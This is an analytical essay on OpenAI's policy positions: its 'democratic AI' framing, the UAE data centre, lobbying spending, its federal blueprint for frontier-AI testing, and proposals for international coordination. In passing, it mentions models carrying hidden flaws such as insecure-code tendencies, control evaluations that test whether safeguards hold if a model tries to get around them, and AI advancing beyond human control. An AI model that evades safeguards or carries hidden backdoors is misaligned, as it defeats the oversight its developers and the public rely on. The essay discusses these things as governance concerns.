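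In these texts, the second meaning, about origin, gradually becomes the main one. OpenAI's paper on the programme's security listed a broad coalition "to promote U.S.-built democratic AI" as one of its guiding principles. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI contrasted American-led AI with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". In *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), which Lehane introduced with an appeal to Europe, OpenAI wrote of ensuring that AI around the world is based on "American rather than PRC technology". That wording leaves no obvious place for a French company, even one that met every item in OpenAI's May definition.

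In the 2023 essay, "democratic" meant that people around the world would have a say over the limits on AI systems. OpenAI still alluded to this idea when it launched OpenAI for Countries, saying it was excited about "future directions for global democratic input". But when a government buys a data centre, its citizens get no vote on what the supplier builds next.

### What makes an AI system democratic?

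OpenAI's texts suggest four ways to judge whether an AI system is democratic or authoritarian: by who made it, what values its makers trained into it, who governs it, or who uses it and for what. These criteria give different answers in three cases. The first is a Chinese open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download) that an American organization runs on its own servers. The second is OpenAI's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The third is an American company selling a model to an authoritarian government.

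| Test | Chinese open model on American servers | OpenAI data centre in the UAE | US model sold to an authoritarian government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Trained values | Doubtful on topics that Beijing censors, but the user can retrain it | Mostly passes, with some local restrictions | Depends on what the buyer asks for |
| Governance | American law and the user | A US company, US export rules and a monarchy | The buyer, within the limits of a contract |
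| Use | Whatever the law allows a free user | Officials, companies and the public | State power without elections to check it |

The Chinese model fits OpenAI's definition of democratic AI surprisingly well. A hospital in Ohio that runs it on its own machines sends no data to China, and the developer cannot switch it off. The hospital can also alter the model, which gives it more of the freedom to "work with and direct AI" that the definition requires than OpenAI's own closed models would. The model's trained values are a defect, since Chinese developers must keep their public products in line with official doctrine, and many of their models avoid or distort subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings. Users can reduce this defect by further training, as the American company Perplexity did in 2025 with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A hidden flaw, such as a tendency to write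 insecure code in certain circumstances, would be harder to find. That is a good reason for caution about a supplier, but it is a security problem and would be just as bad in a model from a democracy.

American companies still disagreed about open models in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build powerful open models, but not for a blanket ban. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg presented wide access to AI as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. His argument gives "democratic" another meaning, which depends more on how many people have the technology than on their nationality. This is close to OpenAI's statement that democratic AI should discourage the concentration of power. Axios reported that Altman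 was trying to take both sides in the dispute.

The Emirati case is harder for OpenAI because the company chose it as the first partnership in its programme. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi and described the programme as "rooted in democratic values". The cluster is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, and the Emirati company G42 would lead the consortium building it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42's chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. Sherwood News pointed out that it was odd to lay "democratic rails" in a monarchy with a history of human rights violations.

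OpenAI has also had to decide how far a localized ChatGPT may adapt to a government's wishes. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company was preparing a version for the Emirati government that would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict content. One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would express political views consistent with the monarchy's. This account is some evidence of what the UAE wanted, but weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to build.

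On the same day, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) set limits on localization, which may change a model's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". Where the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it will tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. This is better than silent censorship, but OpenAI made these promises for products it provides directly to consumers, and the version Albergotti described was for government use. The rules that cover every deployment are broader bans on uses such as mass surveillance, persecution and manipulation.

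The partnership has a reasonable defence. The UAE would probably have bought advanced AI from somebody, and under the American arrangement Washington keeps some control over the chips, OpenAI keeps control over access to its models, and ordinary residents get a more candid chatbot than a state-run one would be. This argument for engaging with an undemocratic government may well be sound, but it does not make the data centre democratic. The war with Iran has since raised a more basic worry about the campus. In September 2026 The Straits Times carried a Reuters report, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), that the Emirates was quietly redrawing the plans after the war.

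When an AI system is sold to an authoritarian government, almost the only thing in its favor is its maker's nationality, so much depends on how the government uses it. By early November 2026, Abu Dhabi was using OpenAI's models in a pilot on food imports, part of a plan to help officials check applications for permits and certificates. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials make the final decisions and that each assessment can be traced to a rule. Inspecting imported food hardly seems oppressive, but a security service's use of the same models would be more worrying.

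In July 2026, OpenAI published a set of principles in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). It conceded that some important American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". Strategic alignment may count in an ally's favor but should not alone decide whether OpenAI works with it. The company will also weigh respect for human rights, legal accountability and the risks of the particular use. It refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, decisions to use force without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade oversight.

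These principles are a large improvement on judging AI by its country of origin, because they consider what a government will do with a model and who can hold that government to account. They are weakest when the buyer is a government that can make laws unopposed. The ban on domestic surveillance covers collection and monitoring that is "unauthorized or unconstrained", and an absolute ruler can authorize any surveillance he wants. OpenAI may suspend a partner that breaks the terms, but it acknowledges that it may have limited visibility into what happens in highly sensitive settings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, whom Hendrix quoted, had warned a year earlier that partnerships with states raise serious questions about protecting human rights "against government demands".

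The definition should also apply to the United States. OpenAI's clause about governments amassing control does not exempt the US government, and the company says its agreement with the US Department of War forbids mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. Hendrix and the critics he cited doubted that a close partnership with the Trump administration was a way to spread democracy. By June 2026 OpenAI was also applying the word "democratic" to institutions. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) is about building federal oversight of AI companies. That seems the most defensible use of the word, in which a system is democratic to the extent that the people it affects can find out how it is used and put a stop to that use through courts, elections or a free press.

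A supplier's nationality shows which government can regulate it, demand its records or order it to cut off a customer. A coalition around US-built AI would secure that leverage for the United States, which matters a great deal for American strategy. Calling that leverage "democratic" assumes that it comes with democratic control, which is only partly true in Abu Dhabi.

### Leading first, making rules later

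The two labels support an argument that democracies must first lead in AI and can then set rules for it. In its security paper for OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI puts extending its technological leadership first among its principles, and says that because other nations look to the leaders for guidance, "we can set the global standard". In the paper addressed to Europe, Lehane compared this with the financial system that America and Europe built together, which he said had spread democratic values. In its 2026 principles, OpenAI adds that democratic governments cannot govern powerful AI or defend themselves against it unless they have and understand it.

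The overall reasoning is that countries tend to adopt the standards of whoever supplies their chips, models and data centres. On this view, if China is the supplier, those standards will allow broad surveillance and restrict dissent. No country can set better standards while it is behind in AI, so democracies should win the AI race first.

The history of technology, including ICANN, gives some support to the argument that whoever leads in a technology sets its rules. The European Union is a large exception, because the size of its market lets it set rules even though it has never led in frontier AI. OpenAI had already lobbied Brussels over the AI Act because it could not ignore the law and keep its European customers. But the EU could not bind foreign military programmes or developers that stayed out of its market, and the argument is stronger in those cases.

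The main objection is that the advice encourages a race. When one side announces that it must win, the other has reason to speed up, and both have reason to shorten their safety tests. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described how the United States and China, each regarding AI as critical to the contest for supremacy, were driving an accelerating race to build the most powerful and potentially most dangerous systems first. The same reasoning applies equally to China, and if Beijing also concludes that it must lead before it can safely agree to rules, each government will wait for a lead that the other is determined to prevent.

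Supporters of leading first can answer that the race exists anyway and that a lead provides time for safety work and bargaining power. A developer a year ahead can spend six months making its system safe and still finish first, while one a month ahead cannot. A country with the best chips and models can offer access to countries that accept its rules and deny it to those that refuse, whereas a government with neither would have to rely on persuasion.

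The point about time holds only if the leader eventually slows down and uses the time. The op-ed, the Blueprint and the launch of OpenAI for Countries do not specify how large a lead would be enough or when the leader should turn from building to negotiating. OpenAI's stated principle was to "extend and maintain" the lead. A company that follows this principle without limit will always have a reason to postpone the slower, safer work it wanted the lead for.

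The history of nuclear weapons suggests that bargaining power is even less certain. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, offered in the Baruch Plan to hand the technology to an international authority once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, largely because the Americans would have kept their monopoly until the end of the process. The first treaty limiting the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. The nuclear powers had more success with countries far behind them, most of which accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A lead in AI may similarly help the United States set terms for the Emirates or Brazil but make China less willing to sign an agreement.

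Governments can also act on safety while the race continues. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in 2026, their governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. A Carnegie Endowment author thought the two could reduce risks while still competing, if their goals were modest. In July 2026, over 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories went further in a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to create international tools for deliberately slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control.

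## What OpenAI asked for in Washington

OpenAI set out its requests to the US government most fully in a March 2025 submission to the White House and a June 2026 blueprint for federal law. Over those fifteen months, the company went from asking for purely voluntary cooperation to asking for compulsory tests. In both documents, it wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier AI but did not ask for the kind of international authority its leaders had described in 2023.

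### The submission of March 2025

The Trump administration had invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) replied on 13 March with fifteen pages of proposals on regulation, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI.

Lehane proposed a partnership between AI companies and the Commerce Department, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute, the office that became CAISI that June. Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Government experts would test models, and the companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to federal contracts and protection from liability. That protection included preemption, so participating companies would no longer have to follow state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year, and cited California's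 SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed six months earlier, as an example of the rules he wanted preempted. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

This would have been a very good deal for the companies. A developer could have avoided binding state rules by volunteering for federal tests, and because the tests were optional, no American government could have required one.

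Lehane argued that state laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American developers than against Chinese ones. That is true but incomplete, because Chinese developers have regulators of their own. Since 2023 they have had to register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the Chinese public, a requirement closer to prior approval than anything in SB 1047.

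On exports, Lehane started from the Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers and capped how many advanced chips most of them could buy. He wanted to keep the tiers, remove the caps and move many more countries into the top group:

- Tier I would hold American allies and other countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed little risk of passing chips on.
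- Tier II would hold only countries that had failed to keep American chips and technology from reaching Tier III. They could earn promotion.
- Tier III would hold China and a small group of countries aligned with it, which could not have "democratic AI systems" at all.

He explained the scheme partly in sales terms. The "total addressable market" was the whole world except China and its few allies, and he argued that Washington should help as much of it as possible commit to American systems. The administration dropped the diffusion rule two months later, so OpenAI's version of the tiers never took effect.

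### What OpenAI asked to ban

The submission's request was rather vague, and narrower than the ban on Chinese AI models that news reports described. In one passage, Lehane asked American diplomats to coordinate "global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips", to expand America's market share in Tier I countries. In another, he listed security requirements that the US government could impose on data centres in those countries, including a ban on Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and on models that "violate user privacy" or make data centres less secure, for instance by exposing intellectual property to theft.

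This wording does not make clear whether he meant all Chinese models or only those with the faults he described. He was writing about data centres abroad that use American technology, and buyers in Tier II would have to meet the same requirements to import advanced chips. He did not ask Washington to stop Americans from using DeepSeek, and an OpenAI spokesperson said afterwards that the company did not want to restrict people's use of such models. But a rule for data centres would have a fairly wide effect, because a business that rents computing power can run only what the data centre allows.

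Much of the urgency came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, in January 2025. Lehane judged R1 "at best on par with several US models" but took it as a sign that America's lead was narrowing. He called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He warned that the Chinese Communist Party could force the company to manipulate its models, that Chinese law required it to hand over user data, and that its models were more willing to explain crimes such as identity fraud.

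The warning about the law is the strongest of these, since a Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse an official demand. Lehane offered no evidence that the state controlled DeepSeek, which grew out of a private hedge fund. The privacy risk applies only to the company's own app and website, because R1 is an open-weight model that others can run on their own computers. Lehane also accused the Party of regarding violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw". Later in the same document, he asked Washington to protect AI companies' freedom to train on copyrighted work.

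The submission presents international bodies mainly as places to defend American companies. Lehane wanted the government to keep representing company interests in the bodies that set safety standards, and to encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth" policies. In the copyright section, he wanted the government to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their laws on American AI firms.

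### Altman and prior approval

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing on competition with China. In his written statement, *Winning the AI Race* (Altman, 2025), he expressed confidence that AGI would arrive during Trump's term and said he wanted an American-led version to prevail over an authoritarian one. He did not discuss government approval of new models there, but the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked him how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript.

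Cruz's question was loaded. He described SB 1047 as a sort of "California DMV for AI model registration", but that bill would not have required developers to get state approval before a release, and neither does the EU's law for general-purpose models. In explaining his answer, Altman talked mostly about access to training data, chips and infrastructure, and said little about safety tests. Even so, he did not tell Cruz that two years earlier he had asked another Senate committee for licences and prerelease safety tests.

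Senator Brian Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, "some policy is good", but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned more about how the world works. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the industry needed NIST to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." A year later, OpenAI asked Congress to turn one of NIST's offices into the world's leading evaluator of frontier models.

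The senators' focus had changed as well. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*, pointed out that the 2023 discussion was about restraining AI and the 2025 one was about building it out. The change in Altman's answers is consistent with a wish to please both committees, but also with an honest change of mind.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The California bill that Lehane and Cruz both brought up would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor that the federal government should regulate the security risks of frontier models and that the bill might drive talent out of the state. The legislature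 passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Its successor, SB 53, is lighter. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. While the legislature was considering the bill in August 2025, Lehane asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, but OpenAI did not. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

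In September 2026 Lehane listed SB 53 first among the state laws that OpenAI "has supported". That fairly describes the company's attitude since the law passed, but it overstates OpenAI's support during the debate. OpenAI's positions on SB 53 and SB 1047 are more consistent than they may look, because a company can accept a duty to publish its safety plans while opposing new liability for what its models do.

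### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI reported spending about $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023. This rose to $1.8 million in 2024, according to the Brennan Center, and to just under $3 million in 2025, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.22 million, nearly double the amount a year earlier, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter, a record for the company.

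These are modest sums in Washington. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and Anthropic, which wants stricter rules than OpenAI does, spent $1.6 million against OpenAI's $1 million. So a company's spending shows how much it cares about policy but not which policy it wants. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier.

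OpenAI pays for this lobbying itself, but Leading the Future, the best-known political group linked to the company, has received money from Brockman personally. The group is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Brockman and his wife, Anna, helped launch it in August 2025 alongside the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and have given it tens of millions of dollars. The Brennan Center names the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale as other supporters. Altman also used his own money for his $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund.

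Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations to industry super PACs and "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. The donors it named include OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The total is a reasonable measure of AI money in the midterm elections but a poor guide to OpenAI's share, because it combines corporate and personal donations and includes rivals who want different things. Anthropic, for example, has given $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards.

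Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier safety. OpenAI's president helped pay for the campaign against him, yet by June 2026 the company was recommending the act to Congress as a model. Executives can spend their own money as they like, and the super PAC's aims are not OpenAI's official policy. But a legislator considering whether to sponsor the next safety bill will probably give the campaign against Bores more weight than a paragraph in a policy paper.

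### The blueprint of June 2026

Three weeks after Lehane told reporters that OpenAI would support a global body with China as a member, the company proposed an American law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June. OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt nationally the common elements of three state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315), an approach it called "reverse federalism". Developers of the most capable models would have to evaluate severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents, secure their model weights, protect whistleblowers and hire an independent auditor every year.

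Once this framework was in place, Congress would preempt state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate on other matters, such as children's safety and electricity.

The most important change was in testing. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, which made compulsory what OpenAI had wanted to keep optional in March 2025. The requirement has three large qualifications:

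- It would begin only when CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. OpenAI gave no date.
- CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make the decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded.
- Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it, for lack of staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model without penalty.

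The blueprint's proposal is much weaker than the licensing agency Altman recommended to the Senate in 2023. If CAISI found that a new model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the company could publish that finding, publish a reply and release the model the same day. The company might face lawsuits later, because OpenAI, which had asked for liability protection in 2025, now wrote that the law should not give companies "blanket safe harbors" from liability.

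A test before public release also misses models that a company uses only internally, perhaps to build their successors. OpenAI addressed these separately, in its proposal on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing the next ones. It called RSI potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine developers' progress toward it, including their "highly capable internal deployments". These reviews may be the most valuable idea in the document, since the models that worry OpenAI most could be helping to build their successors long before any customer sees them.

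The international part is much shorter. OpenAI asked Congress to strengthen export controls, close loopholes and maintain America's lead in compute, which it called "a frontier safety strategy" as well as an economic and security priority. It said "democratic nations" should develop compatible safety rules and respond together to serious incidents. It also said the network of AI safety institutes could help governments agree on how to measure RSI and, in time, judge whether everyone was keeping to agreed safeguards.

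China appears dozens of times in the March 2025 submission but never in the blueprint. In remarks to reporters, Lehane had offered to include China, but the blueprint, which set out what OpenAI wanted Congress to do, limited cooperation to democracies. The omission does not prove that the offer was insincere, because a law about American companies need not settle who belongs to a global body. But a member of Congress who read only the blueprint would not have learned of the offer.

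### The White House's version

The blueprint is dated the same day Trump signed his executive order on frontier AI. He had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model, and the final version cut that to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026).

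OpenAI called the White House's 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, "another important step forward", but its own plan differed from the order on most points.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Leading agency | CAISI, a civilian office | The National Security Agency decides which models qualify |
| Dangers | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, RSI | Cyber capabilities |
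| Must developers take part? | Yes, once CAISI is ready | No |
| Time for review | A deadline set by Congress | Up to 30 days before release to "trusted partners" |
| Can the government block a release? | No | The order creates no such power |
| State laws | Congress overrides those on frontier safety | No change |
| Other countries | Cooperation among democratic nations | No provision |

OpenAI was therefore asking for more regulation than the administration was willing to impose, which it had not done in March 2025. The two agreed, however, about the power to stop a release.

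The order is voluntary in form, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described a substantial new system behind it, including the classified benchmarks and a review window managed by the government. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought OpenAI's design was safer. He argued that a civilian agency that tests mostly in the open is unlikely to turn into a licensing authority, whereas classified testing could in effect become a permit system. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quoted Ball and agreed that CAISI should be responsible, not the NSA.

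### The argument over the blueprint

Mowshowitz, who had harshly criticized OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, said this document exceeded his expectations "a lot". He could imagine accepting the basic trade, in which Congress passes real federal safety rules and the states give up theirs. But he feared that Congress would water down state laws that were already weak, that the administration would enforce the result selectively or not at all, and that lawmakers would then consider the problem solved. He also thought million-dollar fines were too small to matter to companies of this size. He reported that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, liked much of the plan but was extremely wary of preemption. Mowshowitz made his approval conditional on the conduct of OpenAI and "the PACs it supports", so he evidently treated donations by OpenAI's president as the company's own.

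Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the text provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology. She concluded that the "mandatory" evaluation was closer to "advisory", because an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is a government test team with a disclosure rule attached. Publicity and lawsuits might discipline companies over ordinary harms, but neither can undo a catastrophe. She was especially critical of the deadline, which she called "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission", because the busier CAISI became, the less it could constrain anyone. She suggested that the law could grant CAISI a limited extension if it ran out of time.

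The deadline is the blueprint's weakest provision and the easiest to fix. A company has good reason to want a deadline, because without one a regulator can delay a product indefinitely without finding anything wrong with it. But that does not justify releasing the model when time runs out. An extension of a few weeks would give CAISI a chance to finish and still protect the company from endless delay.

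Khan's worry about timing is harder to address. Congress can override state law in a day, but scientists have no agreed way to measure RSI or loss of control, and very few outside auditors are qualified to examine a frontier laboratory. If preemption took effect first, SB 53, which is already in force, would be replaced by a federal system that could not yet function. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come once the federal framework was in place, but a statute can be "in place" for years before the agency it relies on is ready. The blueprint explicitly allows for such a wait before compulsory testing begins.

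She also noticed that CAISI would develop its measurements with the companies it measures. "Whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous," she wrote. She thought that with only about five frontier developers in the country, the government might do better to assess them itself than to build a private industry of auditors whom the companies would hire and pay.

Anthropic asked for more than OpenAI did. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, it proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed the tests.

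Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's position in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He argued that frontier safety needs federal testers because states lack the classified information, expertise and resources. He said different rules in every state would confuse customers and take engineers away from safety work, and that start-ups would suffer most. He also wanted a predictable federal process so that defenders of hospitals and power grids could get capable models before attackers did. In his view, a national standard would give the United States something to offer other countries, and federal legislation would be "a strong foundation" for the international forum Altman had just proposed.

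The argument about expertise is persuasive. California has no nuclear weapons laboratory of its own to assess whether a model has dangerous weapons knowledge, and fifty separate classified testing programmes would be absurd. The argument about start-ups is weaker, because the state laws OpenAI cites are aimed at the largest developers. Neither argument justifies denying the federal testers a veto. OpenAI defended that choice by saying that a strong system needs several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". But the blueprint also says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards, even though it leaves the decision to the company when CAISI and the company disagree about whether a model is safe to release.

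### Second thoughts in California

In July Lehane had warned states against "policy creep" and said that they should not conduct highly technical reviews. By 9 September his emphasis had changed. Lehane now said that states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" until Congress acted, and he endorsed four California bills:

- SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks.
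- AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence.
- SB 1119 would require age checks, risk assessments and parental controls for chatbots that act as children's companions.
- AB 1864 would make companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards, as a safeguard against biological weapons.

He wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills in the past and was supporting them after "reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities", but he did not say which ones. The clearest concession was on SB 813. He repeated that OpenAI would prefer the federal government to regulate independent assessments, but backed the state's version in the absence of federal regulation.

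All four bills had already passed the legislature and needed only Newsom's signature, so OpenAI's support came too late to help them through committee, where bills of this kind usually die or lose their strongest provisions. They would place few direct limits on what OpenAI builds, since two concern the people who check AI companies, one concerns children's chatbots and one regulates a different industry. In March 2025 Lehane had cited rapid progress in AI, and DeepSeek's in particular, to argue for freeing American companies from state rules, but eighteen months later he cited rapid progress to argue for more state rules, along with mandatory federal requirements and international standards for when development should slow or stop.

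## The May 2026 briefing and the statements that led to it

OpenAI had already said most of what Lehane told reporters on 13 May 2026. Over the previous six months, the company had written about coordinating with agencies in several countries, Altman had again suggested something like the IAEA, and Lehane's department had proposed a global network of AI institutes. Lehane combined these ideas and proposed that the United States lead and that China be included.

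### Two theories of AI progress

In *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025, OpenAI said it thought its systems were "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". It called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and hoped research would help the world decide "whether the whole field should slow development" as AI came closer to improving itself.

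OpenAI's advice to governments depended on which of two theories about AI was right. According to one, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, so people will have time to adapt and ordinary public policy will work. OpenAI thought this was roughly true of AI at the level of late 2025, so it concluded that most developers, open-source models and uses should face very little new regulation, and certainly not a "50-state patchwork".

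The other theory is that superintelligence will arrive and spread faster than any earlier technology. OpenAI reasoned that if society cannot adapt in the normal way, "typical regulation" will not achieve much either. OpenAI would then probably need to work with government agencies in several countries, including the safety institutes, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

This reasoning is only half convincing. Legislatures are slow, and a security agency can react to a new model within days. But an agency can give a company orders only if a law allows it to, and no law gave CAISI that power. If a technology may suddenly speed up, that is a reason to pass the law early and let an agency update the details, which is roughly what Altman recommended to the Senate in 2023. Otherwise governments would have to rely on the companies' goodwill when the danger was greatest.

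OpenAI also did not explain how anyone would know that AI had stopped being a normal technology. Seven months later, the company reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement in today's systems" in a passage of its June blueprint that Mowshowitz reproduced. By OpenAI's own reasoning, the most advanced systems were then leaving the category that needed little regulation.

In the same post, OpenAI urged the leading laboratories to share what they learned about new risks and to find "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics". It suggested that they agree on standards for control evaluations, which test whether a developer's safeguards would hold if a model tried to get around them. OpenAI compared this process to the creation of building codes and fire standards, which it said had saved countless lives. This good comparison supports something stronger than an agreement among companies, since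 the law requires builders to follow a fire code and an inspector can close a building that doesn't comply.

### Altman's speech in Delhi

Altman mentioned the nuclear agency again on 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028.

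Near the end of his keynote, Altman said that the world obviously and "urgently" needed regulation or safeguards, as it had for other powerful technologies, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). He added that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to help countries coordinate on AI. NDTV's *OpenAI ChatGPT chief Sam Altman at Delhi summit shares one thing* quotes his one requirement for this body, that it be able to "rapidly respond to changing circumstances".

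In his Delhi speech, Altman said that regulation was urgent and that the world may need an agency for coordination. AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) reported these as separate points, while the headline of Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), "Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator", was firmer than the speech. Altman did not mention inspections, audits or restrictions on deployment, which he, Brockman and Sutskever had listed among the agency's powers in 2023.

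North Korea tested a bomb thirteen years after the IAEA's Board found it in breach of its obligations, so the agency is an odd model for a body meant to act quickly. Its system for reporting nuclear accidents fits Altman's description better. Under a convention that governments adopted after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, a country that has a nuclear accident must promptly notify the agency and any neighbours at risk, and the agency passes the warning on. An AI body could run a similar system for stolen models and models that had started attacking computer networks. This would be useful and fairly cheap, and governments would accept it much more readily than inspectors. But the body would act only after something had gone wrong, and the 2023 essay had argued that the world could not wait for that with superintelligence.

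Altman spent much of the speech on power. He warned that "centralization of this technology in one company or country could lead to ruin", and said it was worth letting some things go wrong to avoid "cemented totalitarian control". Nine months earlier he had told a Senate committee that he wanted the whole world to use the American stack, from chips to applications. He could argue that one country can supply the technology without controlling it, because people everywhere can use it for their own purposes, but that holds only as long as the supplier's government doesn't cut anyone off.

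Altman admitted that nobody yet knew how to think about superintelligence "being aligned with dictators in totalitarian countries". This is a problem for any international safety body. Research that makes AI systems reliably do what their operators want would protect the public from a system that escapes control, but it would also give a dictator a more obedient system. If the body includes authoritarian governments, its members will have to decide which safety research to share.

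He also said that people would probably need superintelligence's help to design fair ways of governing it. He may be right, but an agency meant to supervise the first superintelligence would have to be designed before that system could advise on it.

At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

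### The network of institutes

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The company's global affairs team, which Lehane heads, wrote it, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). Most of its twenty ideas concern the American economy, such as a public wealth fund and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. The last idea in OpenAI's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, is an "International AI coordination network", through which AI institutes around the world would share information about risks, coordinate their evaluations and respond to crises.

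The summary does not name any member countries or explain how the proposal differs from the existing network, whose institutes were already coordinating evaluations and sharing what they learned. When institutes from ten members launched that network in November 2024, they had the results of a joint testing exercise and a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, according to NIST's *FACT SHEET*. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) described the exercise as an evaluation of models in several languages. The institutes also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, sound and text.

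Responding to crises would be new, and it matches what Altman had asked for in Delhi. Suppose testers in Tokyo found that a newly released model could break into hospital networks. A crisis network could warn the other governments within hours and help hospitals close the gaps. But most of the institutes have no power to take a model off the market, so each government would have to act under its own laws.

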